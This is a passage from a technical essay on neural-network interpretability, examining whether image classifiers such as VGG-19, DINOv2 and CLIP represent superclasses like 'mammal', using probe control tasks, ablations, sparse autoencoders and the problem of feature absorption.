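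A random group of 218 classes would contain about 26 dog breeds on average, while *mammal* contains 118. A *mammal* classifier could therefore easily outperform classifiers for random groups even if the network grouped only dogs. A harder control would keep all 118 dog breeds and replace the other 100 classes with random ones, such as teapots and lizards. If *mammal* did no better than this control, its lead over the ordinary random groups would be due to the dogs.

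### Control tasks for probes

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a similar control for language models in 2019. They wanted to know whether a probe that predicts parts of speech reads them from the model or learns them itself. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always get tag 7 and "run" tag 3. The language model can't have learned these tags, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

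They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe and a small neural network predicted the real parts of speech about equally well, but the neural network was much better at predicting the random tags, so its selectivity was far lower. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second, but less selective. Choosing a layer by accuracy alone would therefore have favoured the first, which was the wrong choice or at least a doubtful one.

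In an image network, the leaf class corresponds to the word. Assigning a random tag to each leaf class produces random superclasses, so the two controls are almost the same. Giving each *photograph* a random label would instead test whether the classifier can memorise photographs, and any success would disappear on new ones. A random superclass is the more relevant control because new photographs of its leaf classes still belong to it.

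Selectivity would also help compare layers. Random groups should be harder to read in early layers, where the leaf classes are still mixed up, than near the output, so the layer with the highest score for *mammal* may not be the one where *mammal* has the largest lead over its controls.

#### Groups that appear without labels

A linear classifier trained on labels can separate classes that do not form distinct groups in the data. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) notes that a linear probe can divide even data of uniform density. It therefore compares probe accuracy in ResNet-152 and a vision transformer with how well groups found without labels match the true classes. The adjusted Rand index measures this match, and is close to 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The comparison covers 300 leaf classes as well as the division into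 animals and objects.

If mammals appeared as a separate cluster, we would know that the grouping came from the network rather than the classifier. But the network could also group mammals without putting them all in one cluster. They could form several clusters on the same side of a boundary, sharing one strong feature but differing in others.

### Mammals that the classifier has not seen

Testing a classifier on new members of the category answers Cover's objection better than any score on the old ones. A classifier that has learned *mammal* from dogs, cats and horses might recognise a monkey, but if a group is chosen at random, no classifier can work out from its other members whether it includes the goldfish.

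Orhan's derivation shows why the number of neurons matters here too. Of all the separable splits of 1,000 averages, the share that leave a new class free to go on either side is

$$\frac{C(1000,\,N-1)}{C(1000,\,N)}.$$

With 512 neurons, there is about a 97.5% chance that a classifier that fits every existing class perfectly puts no constraint on where the next one goes. With 20 neurons the chance is about 2%, so a perfect fit would nearly always determine where the next class goes. 37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, an essay on pattern recognition, objects that Cover's count treats all labelings as equally probable, which never happens in practice. That is a fair criticism of the count as a guide to real problems, but the hypothesis under test here is that the labeling is arbitrary.

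Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras and Aleksander Madry built a benchmark called BREEDS on this idea in 2020. They revised WordNet's hierarchy to follow appearance more closely, used it to group ImageNet's leaf classes into superclasses, and divided the members of each superclass into two sets. A network learns the superclass from one set and is tested on the other, so it might learn *dog* from some breeds and then have to recognise different ones. Accuracy dropped on the new members, often by 30 percentage points or more. The networks still did much better than chance, so they had learned something general, but much of what they had learned was specific to the members they had seen.

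BREEDS trains the whole network on superclass labels. To test HINT's classifiers, one would leave the network unchanged and withhold some mammals only from the classifier's training data. Withholding all the primates, all the hoofed animals or all the whales would be a real test, whereas withholding one dog breed in ten is nearly useless because close relatives of every missing breed remain. Whole groups of negatives should be withheld too. A classifier trained to tell mammals from birds and furniture should also reject reptiles.

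Even this test is easier than it could be, because the network learned the primates as leaf classes during its own training. A stricter experiment would leave the primates out of that training too, so success would mean that the network's general features extend to mammals it wasn't trained on. The simpler experiment is enough to answer the objection about arbitrary groups, but Wang and colleagues don't report either.

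### Habitat and background

Testing a classifier on kinds of animal it wasn't trained on doesn't rule out every shortcut. Most land mammals in photographs stand on grass, earth or a carpet, while fish are in water and many birds are in the sky or on branches. A mammal classifier that had learned to detect "ground" could correctly classify an unfamiliar species of antelope without detecting anything about its body.

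The usual check is to cut the animals out and paste them onto other backgrounds. Kai Xiao and colleagues did this in *Noise or Signal* (2020) with nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, including dogs, reptiles and wheeled vehicles. They compared accuracy on new backgrounds from the same group with accuracy on backgrounds from a random group. Networks also scored well above chance on backgrounds with no object. With the most misleading backgrounds, they misclassified up to 87.5% of photographs whose foreground they could otherwise recognise. More accurate networks tended to rely on the background less.

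For *mammal*, the most informative images would be a husky pasted onto a coral reef and a shark pasted onto a lawn. If the classifier's confidence depends on the animal rather than the background, it has learned about animals. Sorting ordinary photographs by setting is less work and avoids the unnatural edges that pasting creates, but few photographs show animals in unusual settings.

HINT's supplement contains some weak evidence of this kind. The *whole* classifier covers 82.2% of the salient region on photographs of carnivores and 82.6% on primates, but only 56.9% on aquatic mammals. The reason could be the water, the small number of whales and their relatives in ImageNet, or their shape. The rank correlation between the classifier's scores and the saliency map is a little higher for aquatic mammals (57.0%) than for primates (53.7%), so the classifier ranks the positions about as well but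 marks fewer of them. The same comparison for the *mammal* classifier, with fish as a second set, would be more useful.

### Readable and used

All these controls test whether a classifier can read a category from a layer's activations. Even if it can, the network might not use that information.

For example, when the lion photograph was altered to look like a bird, the evidence for *mammal* was still readable but didn't determine the network's answer.

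Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili try to go from showing that a concept can be read from a network's neurons to showing that the network uses it. They ask whether the concept is necessary or sufficient for an output class, and they describe these as causal relations learned by the network. They call a concept necessary if every image that the network assigns to the class also shows the concept. In a taxonomy, this test would be misleading. Huskies are mammals, so a good *mammal* classifier and a good *husky* output will agree that every husky is a mammal, even if the two depend on entirely different neurons. To find out whether they do, one has to change the neurons, because observing more images can't distinguish the two cases.

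### Switching neurons off

In an ablation, the researcher sets the chosen neurons to zero, or to their average values, at every position of the feature map. The rest of the network then runs as usual. If $A_c$ is the accuracy on leaf class $c$ before the change and $A_c^{-S}$ the accuracy with the set of neurons $S$ switched off, the damage is

$$D_c = A_c - A_c^{-S}.$$

Switching off a set of *mammal* neurons should do more damage, on average, to the 218 mammal classes than to the other 782. It should also damage the mammal classes more than switching off other sets of 20 equally active neurons does.

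The kind of error is just as informative. Suppose accuracy on huskies falls from 80% to 50%. If the network labels the newly misclassified huskies as malamutes, the neurons carried details that distinguish dogs from each other. If it labels them as mushrooms and airliners, the neurons carried something closer to *mammal*. Class accuracies would not distinguish these cases, since $D_c = 30$ points in both, but counting how many mammal photographs get a non-mammal label would.

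A negative result is hard to interpret because switching off 20 neurons might do no harm even if the network uses the information they carry. This could happen if many neurons are interchangeable, as they seem to be in VGG-16. Ablating progressively larger sets would help to show whether this is the case.

Wang and colleagues ran no test of this kind. The "ablation study" in the HINT paper swaps parts of the method, comparing five saliency methods and three ways of choosing neurons, but it leaves the network intact. HINT therefore provides no direct evidence that VGG-19 uses neuron 445 to recognise mammals.

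#### Results on image networks

Recent experiments show that such tests are feasible. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes Topo-Omni, a model whose units are arranged on a sheet, with face-selective units grouped in clusters. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in its image encoder made the model worse at recognising faces, and the researchers compared the effect across four categories of picture. They also tested face recognition after suppressing units selective for bodies, scenes or objects, which is a much better comparison than suppressing random units.

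In the reverse experiment, increasing the activity of face-selective units pushed the model towards perceiving a face, whatever the picture showed. For a superclass, the equivalent would be to increase the activity of the *mammal* neurons on a photograph of a lizard and see whether the network's answers move to mammal classes. Faces are a favourable case, however, because they look much more alike than mammals do. The model also has spatial clusters, so it may separate its categories more neatly than an ordinary network.

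*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) starts from one photograph of a Birman cat. The method reconstructs an image $\tilde V_i$ from each neuron $i$ and computes how much of its energy falls in a region $R$, here the tail:

$$\text{ECR}_i = \frac{\sum_{(u,v)\in R}\lVert \tilde V_i(u,v)\rVert^2}{\sum_{(u,v)}\lVert \tilde V_i(u,v)\rVert^2}.$$

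The researchers then removed neurons in descending order of this ratio, in ascending order, and in 50 random orders. They applied the same ranking to every Birman test photograph. Neurons with a high ratio had more influence on the predictions, so a ranking from a single cat also worked for the breed. This shows that the network uses these neurons, but the evidence is for a feature of one leaf class. Other cats have tails too, and recording which other cat classes lose accuracy would show whether the network uses the neurons to recognise Birmans specifically or cats in general.

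*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) contains the closest published test to the one HINT lacks. Its method, CODEC, identifies "modes", groups of neurons that act on the output together. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the researchers found the mode in ResNet-50 most correlated with the class. They then either removed that mode's top neurons or kept only those, and compared accuracy with the intact network's. Removing 2% of the neurons, taken from the two modes most correlated with the black widow spider class, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left the other classes largely unaffected.

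Researchers report that they could also remove or preserve whole taxonomic categories, even though the network has no output for them. This is the best evidence so far that neurons selected for a superclass affect the network's answers. However, the removed neurons might serve the category as a whole, or they might be a collection in which some serve terriers, some cats and some bears, since removing such a collection would also wipe out the category. One could test this by selecting neurons using only half of the member classes, removing them, and measuring the damage to the other half. If the neurons are shared, removing them should impair recognition of both halves.

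*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reviews two older results that seem to conflict. Morcos and colleagues removed single neurons and found that a neuron's selectivity for a class didn't predict how much it contributed to generalisation. Zhou and colleagues also removed single neurons, but they measured accuracy for each class separately and found that a few neurons dominated the accuracy of particular classes.

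The difference in measures probably explains much of this. If removing a neuron reduces accuracy on five leaf classes from 80% to 0, the average across 1,000 classes falls by only 0.4 points, so a neuron that is vital for five classes looks unimportant. Overall accuracy is therefore the wrong measure for a superclass as well. Neither selectivity nor a high score in HINT is enough to establish use.

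### The case against arbitrary grouping

Those who think networks group mammals or animals can cite three kinds of evidence: classifiers succeed with few neurons, they succeed on new collections of photographs, and errors follow the taxonomy. Each has gaps, but anyone who argues that the grouping is arbitrary would have to explain all three.

HINT's *animal* classifier located most of the birds in CUB-200-2011 with only 51 of VGG-16's neurons. By Cover's count, 51 neurons can separate only about $10^{-216}$ of the possible splits of the class averages, so a classifier that separated the animal averages from the rest would be very unlikely to have done so by luck. The good result for *random* neurons supports this, because a category that can be read from almost any tenth of a layer is even less likely to be an arbitrary union of classes. But locating birds is weak evidence of such a separation,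 because drawing a box around a bird requires much less than telling 398 animal classes from 602 others. An F1 score for a classifier with 20 neurons, compared with the scores of random superclasses, would provide the missing evidence.

The classifiers succeeded on CUB-200-2011 and PASCAL VOC 2007 without further training, so they hadn't simply memorised ImageNet's photographs. This doesn't test whether they recognise branches of the taxonomy that were missing from their training examples. The *animal* classifier's positive examples included birds, and a classifier trained on a random group that included ImageNet's birds would also transfer to new bird photographs.

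The errors provide evidence that no probe can have created. Kang and Lin (2021), in *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers*, worked only from confusion matrices. If $\hat M_{ij}$ is the share of photographs of class $i$ that a network assigns to class $j$, their similarity score is

$$S_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\hat M_{ij} + \hat M_{ji}\bigr).$$

If a network classifies 5% of cats as dogs and 7% of dogs as cats, the similarity of the two classes is 0.06. The algorithm merges the most similar classes, averages the similarities between the merged groups, and repeats until one tree remains. Kang and Lin applied it to two networks trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. For eight of the ten classes, both trees had the same structure as WordNet. The exceptions were birds and frogs, which the less accurate network confused often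 enough for the algorithm to pair them.

The eight classes are four animals and four vehicles, and a random division into two groups of four would have a 1 in 35 chance of matching that split. The agreement of the finer branches makes luck even less likely. But the data are limited, because the better network was 97.61% accurate and so made only about 239 errors on the standard 10,000 test pictures, spread over 90 possible confusions. ImageNet gives stronger support, since ResNet-50's wrong answers there stay within the right superclass about twice as often as expected by chance.

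Visual similarity alone could produce errors of this kind. Cats look more like dogs than like lorries, so a crude comparison of outlines would make some of the same mistakes. This is a weak objection for an image network, which can only group things by appearance, but it does mean that a successful classifier is evidence only of a visual category. A network that puts whales with fish, or a Komondor near a mop, is using appearance, whereas WordNet groups animals by descent.

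Arbitrary grouping is therefore a poor explanation for the *animal* classifier's success. The evidence for *mammal* and *carnivore* is weaker, because a detector for dogs and other furry animals would also work with few neurons, transfer to new photographs and make errors within the right branch of the hierarchy. Ruling out such a detector would require training the classifier on dogs and testing it on horses, monkeys and whales.

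## Classifiers built on learned features instead of neurons

HINT's classifiers assign weights to neurons, but many neurons mix concepts, like the one that ResNet-50 uses for both mops and the Komondor. Researchers often explain this by superposition. A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly so. Since a photograph shows few concepts, a network can use the extra directions with little interference. Each concept then has its own direction, and each neuron contributes to many concepts. On this view, researchers should look for these directions rather than for "the mammal neurons".

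Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) caution in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a neuron looks mixed only relative to human vocabulary, since the pictures that activate it may share a pattern we have no word for.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns such directions from the activations alone. The simplest kind turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers $z$ and then rebuilds $x$ from that list:

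$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and each feature has a direction in the original layer, which is its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second adds up the activity of all features, so training favours using only a few at a time, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy is traded for using fewer features. A common variant, the TopK autoencoder, keeps the $k$ strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Neither kind uses labels, so researchers name each feature afterwards by looking at the pictures that activate it most.

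In the simple version, a feature is active exactly when $w \cdot x + b > 0$, where $w$ is its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b$ is a constant. A feature is therefore a linear classifier over all the neurons of the layer, and differs from a probe only in how its weights are trained. If no linear classifier can separate mammals from everything else, no single feature of this kind can either.

Several features together can isolate some concepts that a single feature cannot. Zhang and colleagues prove that a group of features that must all be active can isolate a concept if no example from outside the concept lies within its convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all its members. In the earlier square, with tigers at $(0,0)$, zebras at $(1,1)$, lions at $(1,0)$ and cows at $(0,1)$, no straight line could separate the striped animals from the others. One feature that is active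 when $x - y < 0.5$ excludes the lions, and another that is active when $y - x < 0.5$ excludes the cows, so only tigers and zebras activate both. Although suitable features can exist, an autoencoder trained without labels may not find them.

### Forty autoencoders on DINOv2

In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Matthew Olson, Musashi Hinck and colleagues looked for features that match whole branches of WordNet. They trained 40 autoencoders on ImageNet photographs, one for the class token at each layer of DINOv2. The token has 1,536 values, and each autoencoder has 12,288 features and about 38 million weights.

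For each feature, they collect the set $C$ of leaf classes that activate it and find the lowest common hypernym $h$, the WordNet entry with the fewest leaf classes that still contains all of $C$. They then compute two scores:

$$\text{height} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{\omega \in C} \mathrm{dist}(\omega, h), \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|},$$

where $\mathrm{dist}$ counts the links between a leaf class and $h$, and $L(h)$ is the set of all leaf classes below $h$. Height measures how general the group is, and coverage measures how much of it the feature responds to.

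For a feature that responds to the grey whale and the killer whale, the lowest common hypernym is *whale*. The grey whale is two links below it, through *baleen whale*, and the killer whale is three links below, through *toothed whale* and *dolphin*, so the average height is 2.5. ImageNet has no other whales, so the coverage is 2/2, or 1. If the feature also responded to goldfish, the lowest common hypernym would become *vertebrate*, which has 337 leaf classes, and the coverage would drop to 0.009. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that one stray class can ruin the score of an otherwise coherent feature.

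At layer 24, most features responded either to a single class or to many dissimilar ones. The notable exception responded to seven species of bird. Their lowest common hypernym was *bird*, which includes 59 classes, so the feature's coverage was 7/59, or 0.119. At layer 36, 90 features that responded to more than one class had a coverage of exactly 1. They included features for whales, sharks and rays, woodwind instruments, and warships.

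Chance can't easily explain the 90 matches. Even if WordNet had 200 entries with exactly two leaf classes, 12,288 random pairs of classes would match one only about five times. DINOv2 was also trained without labels, so these groups can't be a by-product of learning leaf classes, as they might be in VGG-19. But the groups are small. ImageNet has only two whale classes and five shark and ray classes, and none of the published examples has nearly as many classes as *mammal*, which has 218. The features are therefore good evidence for the lower branches of the taxonomy but provide little evidence about the upper ones.

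The researchers also trained 40 linear probes to predict the leaf classes. The probes failed on the early layers and improved towards the output. The autoencoders could rebuild the early class tokens almost perfectly with very few active features, but the later ones were harder to rebuild. Both trends make sense because DINOv2's class token, like ViT-B/16's, gathers information about the photograph gradually. Olson and colleagues suggest measuring information without labels by how hard the class token is for the autoencoder to rebuild. This measure would need care, since random noise is also hard to rebuild.

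The paper's discussion section states that early layers align more strongly with the hierarchy. This is probably a slip, because it contradicts the paper's results and abstract, as well as the probe curve.

### What a parent feature should do

A feature for *whale* and another for *grey whale* don't yet make a hierarchy. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out what a parent and its children should do:

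| Requirement | Applied to *mammal* and *dog* |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can recognise what each feature stands for |
| Abstractness | Pictures that activate *dog* are more alike than pictures that activate *mammal* |
| Sibling similarity | *Dog*, *cat* and the other children of *mammal* resemble each other |
| Implication | *Mammal* is active whenever *dog* is |
| Dominance | *Mammal* is usually at least as strong as *dog* |
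| Refinement | When *mammal* is active, one of its children usually is too |
| Correlation | *Mammal* gets stronger as its children get stronger |

They measure each requirement without labels, for example by using the image encoder to score how similar a feature's pictures are to each other. They check the abstractness measure on ImageNet's hierarchy, where it ranks the child as more specific than the parent in 94% of parent-child pairs.

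They then tested six types of autoencoder on encodings from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4, a language model that accepts images. The training pictures came from a collection of captioned web images. Most of these autoencoders don't state which feature is whose parent, so the researchers drew a link from one feature to another if the first was active for at least 90% of the second's activity. For CLIP, the resulting graphs looked like this:

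| Autoencoder | How it differs from a plain one | Features in the graph | At the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | plain | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | some groups of features pay a higher sparsity penalty | 974 | 3 |
| ArchMSAE | the first 96 features must rebuild the input alone, then the first 288, and so on | 1,012 | 2 |
| ActMSAE | must rebuild the input from its 64 strongest features, from its 128 strongest, and so on | 3,341 | 1,147 |
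| MP-SAE | picks features one at a time to explain what is left over | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | has two fixed levels | 6,137 | 0 |

Apart from ActMSAE, the methods hardly got beyond two levels, whereas the chain from husky to animal in HINT has six. ActMSAE went deeper, but its features became clearly more specific only from the first level to the second and hardly changed in specificity after that. About 1,700 of them also overlapped heavily with a sibling, so some of the deeper levels may contain near copies instead of finer categories.

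MP-SAE reconstructed the CLIP encodings most accurately, leaving 6% of the variance unexplained compared with 11% for TopK, but it produced no hierarchy. Once it has selected a feature for *dog*, little of the encoding is left for a *mammal* feature to explain. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the features form a taxonomy.

One graph shown by Grandien and colleagues groups various birds under a common parent and divides chickens into roosters, hens and eggs, but it also includes angels, presumably because of their wings. Another has a parent for *pool*, whose children are swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Billiard tables and swimming pools look nothing alike, but CLIP learned from pictures with captions, and the captions use the same word for both, so this parent is a category of language rather than appearance. The researchers deliberately allow links looser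 than "is a kind of", such as the one between chickens and eggs, so even a good score on their measures doesn't mean that a graph agrees with WordNet.

### When the dog feature silences the mammal feature

The sparsity penalty discourages features for general categories. Suppose a layer represents a cat as $m + c$ and a dog as $m + d$, where $m$, $c$ and $d$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other and $m$ represents what mammals share. An autoencoder with separate *mammal* and *dog* features, in directions $m$ and $d$, reconstructs the dog by activating each at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the *dog* feature instead has the direction $(m+d)/\sqrt{2}$, activating it alone at strength $\sqrt{2}$ produces the same vector and reduces the penalty to $1.41\lambda$.

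For this to work, the *mammal* feature must not activate on dogs. Encoder weights of $m - d$ are enough, since they give the feature an input of 1 for the cat and 0 for the dog. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. Training favours a similar result in TopK autoencoders, because leaving out *mammal* frees one of their $k$ places for another feature.

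As a classifier, the *mammal* feature misses all 118 dog breeds, although it responds to cats, horses and monkeys and anyone looking at its strongest pictures would call it a mammal detector. With equal numbers of photographs per class, its recall is 100/218, or 46%, and its F1 score is at most 0.63. A pure dog detector scores 0.70 on the same task. A *carnivore* feature that missed the same breeds would have an F1 score of 0.40. On the coverage measure for DINOv2, the *mammal* feature would score 0.46 and look mediocre, although the direction $m$ is present in every mammal.

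Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption deliberately, using artificial data built from four perpendicular directions. They trained an autoencoder with four features on this data, and it recovered all four directions when they occurred independently. When one direction (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent's feature did not activate if the child was present, and the child's feature absorbed the parent's direction.

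They then found absorption in language models too, using the first letter of a word because it gives a clear right answer. In Gemma-2-2B, one feature detected words that start with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", for which a separate feature fired. The *short* feature points only slightly in the direction of a linear probe for S, about a fifth as much as the main feature does. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount along that direction. Switching it off strongly reduced the model's ability to spell the word. When the researchers first removed the part of the feature along the probe's direction, switching off the rest had no significant effect. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, and changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity reduced it but did not eliminate it.

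Using more features solves the problem if only a few child features have absorbed the parent. For example, adding the *dog* feature to a classifier that uses the *mammal* feature recovers the missing dogs. But if each breed has its own feature and each has absorbed *mammal*, the classifier needs 119 features. Chanin and colleagues distinguish absorption from feature splitting, in which a few recognisable features share a concept, such as one for a capital L at the start of a word and one for a small l. They detect splitting by adding features to a sparse probe one at a time and looking for a jump in the F1 score. They argue that splitting isn't necessarily a problem, because the separate features are still easy to identify.

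In image encoders, Grandien and colleagues also found a softer form of absorption, in which parent and child are both active but the parent often weakens as the child gets stronger. A *mammal* feature with this fault has its lowest values on the most obvious dogs, so any cut-off that excludes lizards may exclude those dogs too. All the types of autoencoder whose graphs they could score had many such families. The complete form is harder to see in their graphs, because a parent that is inactive when its child is active isn't linked to it. Absorption may therefore explain some of the graphs' shallowness.

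#### Building the hierarchy in

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) introduce the H-SAE, whose design makes complete absorption between levels impossible. It has a set of general features, each with its own small autoencoder for more specific features. The *corgi* feature under *dog* can be active only if *dog* is active, and its direction needs to supply only what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs.

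They trained it on a billion activation vectors from a language model. It rebuilt the vectors better than a plain autoencoder and showed less absorption on the first-letter test. It also used more similar features for the same sentence in different languages. Of the 16 entries in the lists of the eight strongest features for an English sentence and for its French translation, an average of 8.4 appeared in only one list, compared with 9.8 for the plain autoencoder.

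The design did badly on images. When Grandien and colleagues trained an H-SAE on CLIP, parents and children were active together as intended, but most of the children had no recognisable meaning. The children of one parent that responded to kitchens and living rooms had no clear connection to either. By the measure of abstractness, children were usually *less* specific than their parents. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this version had far less training data and only 361 parents, against 8,000 or 16,000 in the language experiments. But it does show that forcing features into two levels doesn't by itself produce a taxonomy.

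### A child as its parent plus a difference

The absorption calculation assumed that a dog's vector is the mammal direction plus a component at right angles to it. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) argue for this arrangement in language models in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*.

A language model chooses the next word $y$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(\ell \cdot g(y))$, where $\ell$ represents the text so far and $g(y)$ the word. Adding a multiple $\alpha$ of a vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ to $\ell$ multiplies each word's weight by $\exp(\alpha\,\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot g(y))$. If the vector stands for *animal* and nothing else, it should make animals more likely than flowers without changing the odds between dogs and tigers. That requires $\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot g(y)$ to be the same for every animal word. A mammal is then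 no further along the animal direction than any other animal, so the difference between the two vectors has no component in that direction:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0 .$$

For example, *animal* could be $(2,0,0)$, *mammal* $(2,1,0)$ and *dog* $(2,1,1)$. Each step down the taxonomy adds a new component without changing the earlier ones. A linear classifier that uses only the first component treats all animals alike, as HINT's *animal* classifier would need to.

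Park, Choe and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3 and reported that the geometry agrees with the theory. Their conference slides also show that similarities between the vectors follow distances in WordNet, with shuffled vectors as a control.

Others doubt how much this proves. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the same right angles appear almost everywhere, even where no hierarchy exists. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method covers only the final layer's word vectors and only concepts the model writes as a single token. According to *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), the hierarchy is real but needn't involve exact right angles. It can arise because related words occur near each other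 in text, and the main directions of variation then separate general groups before specific ones.

#### The same geometry in CLIP

Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, apply the idea to photographs. They represent each leaf class by the average of its CLIP vectors and each superclass by the average of its children. Every concept then contributes its difference from its parent, so a cat becomes

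$$a_{\text{cat}} = a_{\text{animal}} + (a_{\text{mammal}} - a_{\text{animal}}) + (a_{\text{cat}} - a_{\text{mammal}}).$$

This equation holds for any vectors because the intermediate terms cancel. The claim specific to CLIP is that the differences are perpendicular to their parents. Nguyen and colleagues report that this is nearly true on ImageNet, but not for random pairings.

Their construction produces much of that result by itself. If a parent $a_p$ is the average of its $b$ children $a_1, \dots, a_b$, then

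$$\sum_{j=1}^{b} (a_j - a_p)\cdot a_p = \Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^{b} a_j - b\,a_p\Bigr)\cdot a_p = 0 .$$

The dot products between the differences and the parent therefore average exactly zero, even if the children are unrelated classes such as huskies, teapots and airliners. Only the spread around zero can carry information about CLIP. A fairer control than random pairings would be to shuffle the leaf classes across the tree, recompute the averages and compare the spread.

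The differences are still useful for classification. Ordinary sparse coding describes a new photograph by repeatedly picking the concept that best matches what remains unexplained, and it may pick both *animal* and *vehicle*. Nguyen and colleagues allow only children of the last concept chosen, so the result is always a path down the tree. To avoid being stuck with an early mistake, they follow several paths at once and keep the one that fits best.

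On ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the chosen concepts matched the true path better than those of the other interpretable methods tested. Accuracy on leaf classes was about the same, and it was higher when there were few photographs per class. The restriction to paths explains part of the gain, because a method that mistakes a husky for a malamute still gets nearly all of the path right. But the search itself makes the concepts consistent, so the method returns a path from *animal* to *cat* even if CLIP recognises cats without using anything like *mammal*.

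### Choosing a basis for a superclass classifier

A *mammal* classifier can use a few selected neurons, a few autoencoder features, or, like an ordinary linear probe, a weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer.

| | Selected neurons | Autoencoder features | Free direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | leaf classes and WordNet | none for training, some to name or choose features | leaf classes and WordNet |
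| Size | 20 weights for HINT's top 20 | about 38 million weights, shared by 12,288 features | 1,536 weights per concept in DINOv2 |
| Measured accuracy | better than random neurons on outlined objects | below linear probes on first letters | F1 of about 0.8 for *mammal* in VGG-19 |
| Link to the network | actual parts of it | approximate, with some activity unexplained | may use information that the network ignores |

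The scores come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the three. The first-letter test comes closest to a direct comparison, and there no autoencoder's best feature matched a linear probe, partly because of absorption. Absorption can affect any general concept that has more specific concepts under it, so there is little reason to expect single features to do better on *mammal*.

Autoencoder features also have the advantage of being learned without the group labels. A free direction is fitted to those labels and needs random superclasses as a control, because by Cover's count 1,536 neurons are enough to separate the averages of any group of leaf classes from the rest. Choosing the best of 12,288 autoencoder features afterwards can still produce a match by chance, but it allows far less freedom than fitting 1,536 weights to the labels. A single feature that responds to all whales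 and nothing else is therefore better evidence that the network groups whales together than a perfect *whale* probe would be.

The lack of an autoencoder feature for a concept is only weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it, because of absorption and because the autoencoder leaves some of the network's activity unexplained. In tests by Grandien and colleagues, the TopK autoencoder left 11% of the variance unexplained in CLIP and 20% in DINOv2. Using selected neurons avoids this reconstruction error, and researchers can switch them off without an autoencoder. But switching off a neuron shared by several concepts affects all of them, so a drop in accuracy for dogs could come from damage to *mammal* or to mop-like textures.

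The experiment on "short" suggests using the methods together, since the researchers needed the probe's direction to find the part of the feature that mattered and an ablation to show that the model used it. For *mammal*, one could train a linear probe, find the autoencoder features whose directions overlap with the probe's, and remove only the overlapping part from the features for individual breeds. If the network then confused huskies with airliners more often, and not just with malamutes, the breed features would also have been encoding *mammal*.
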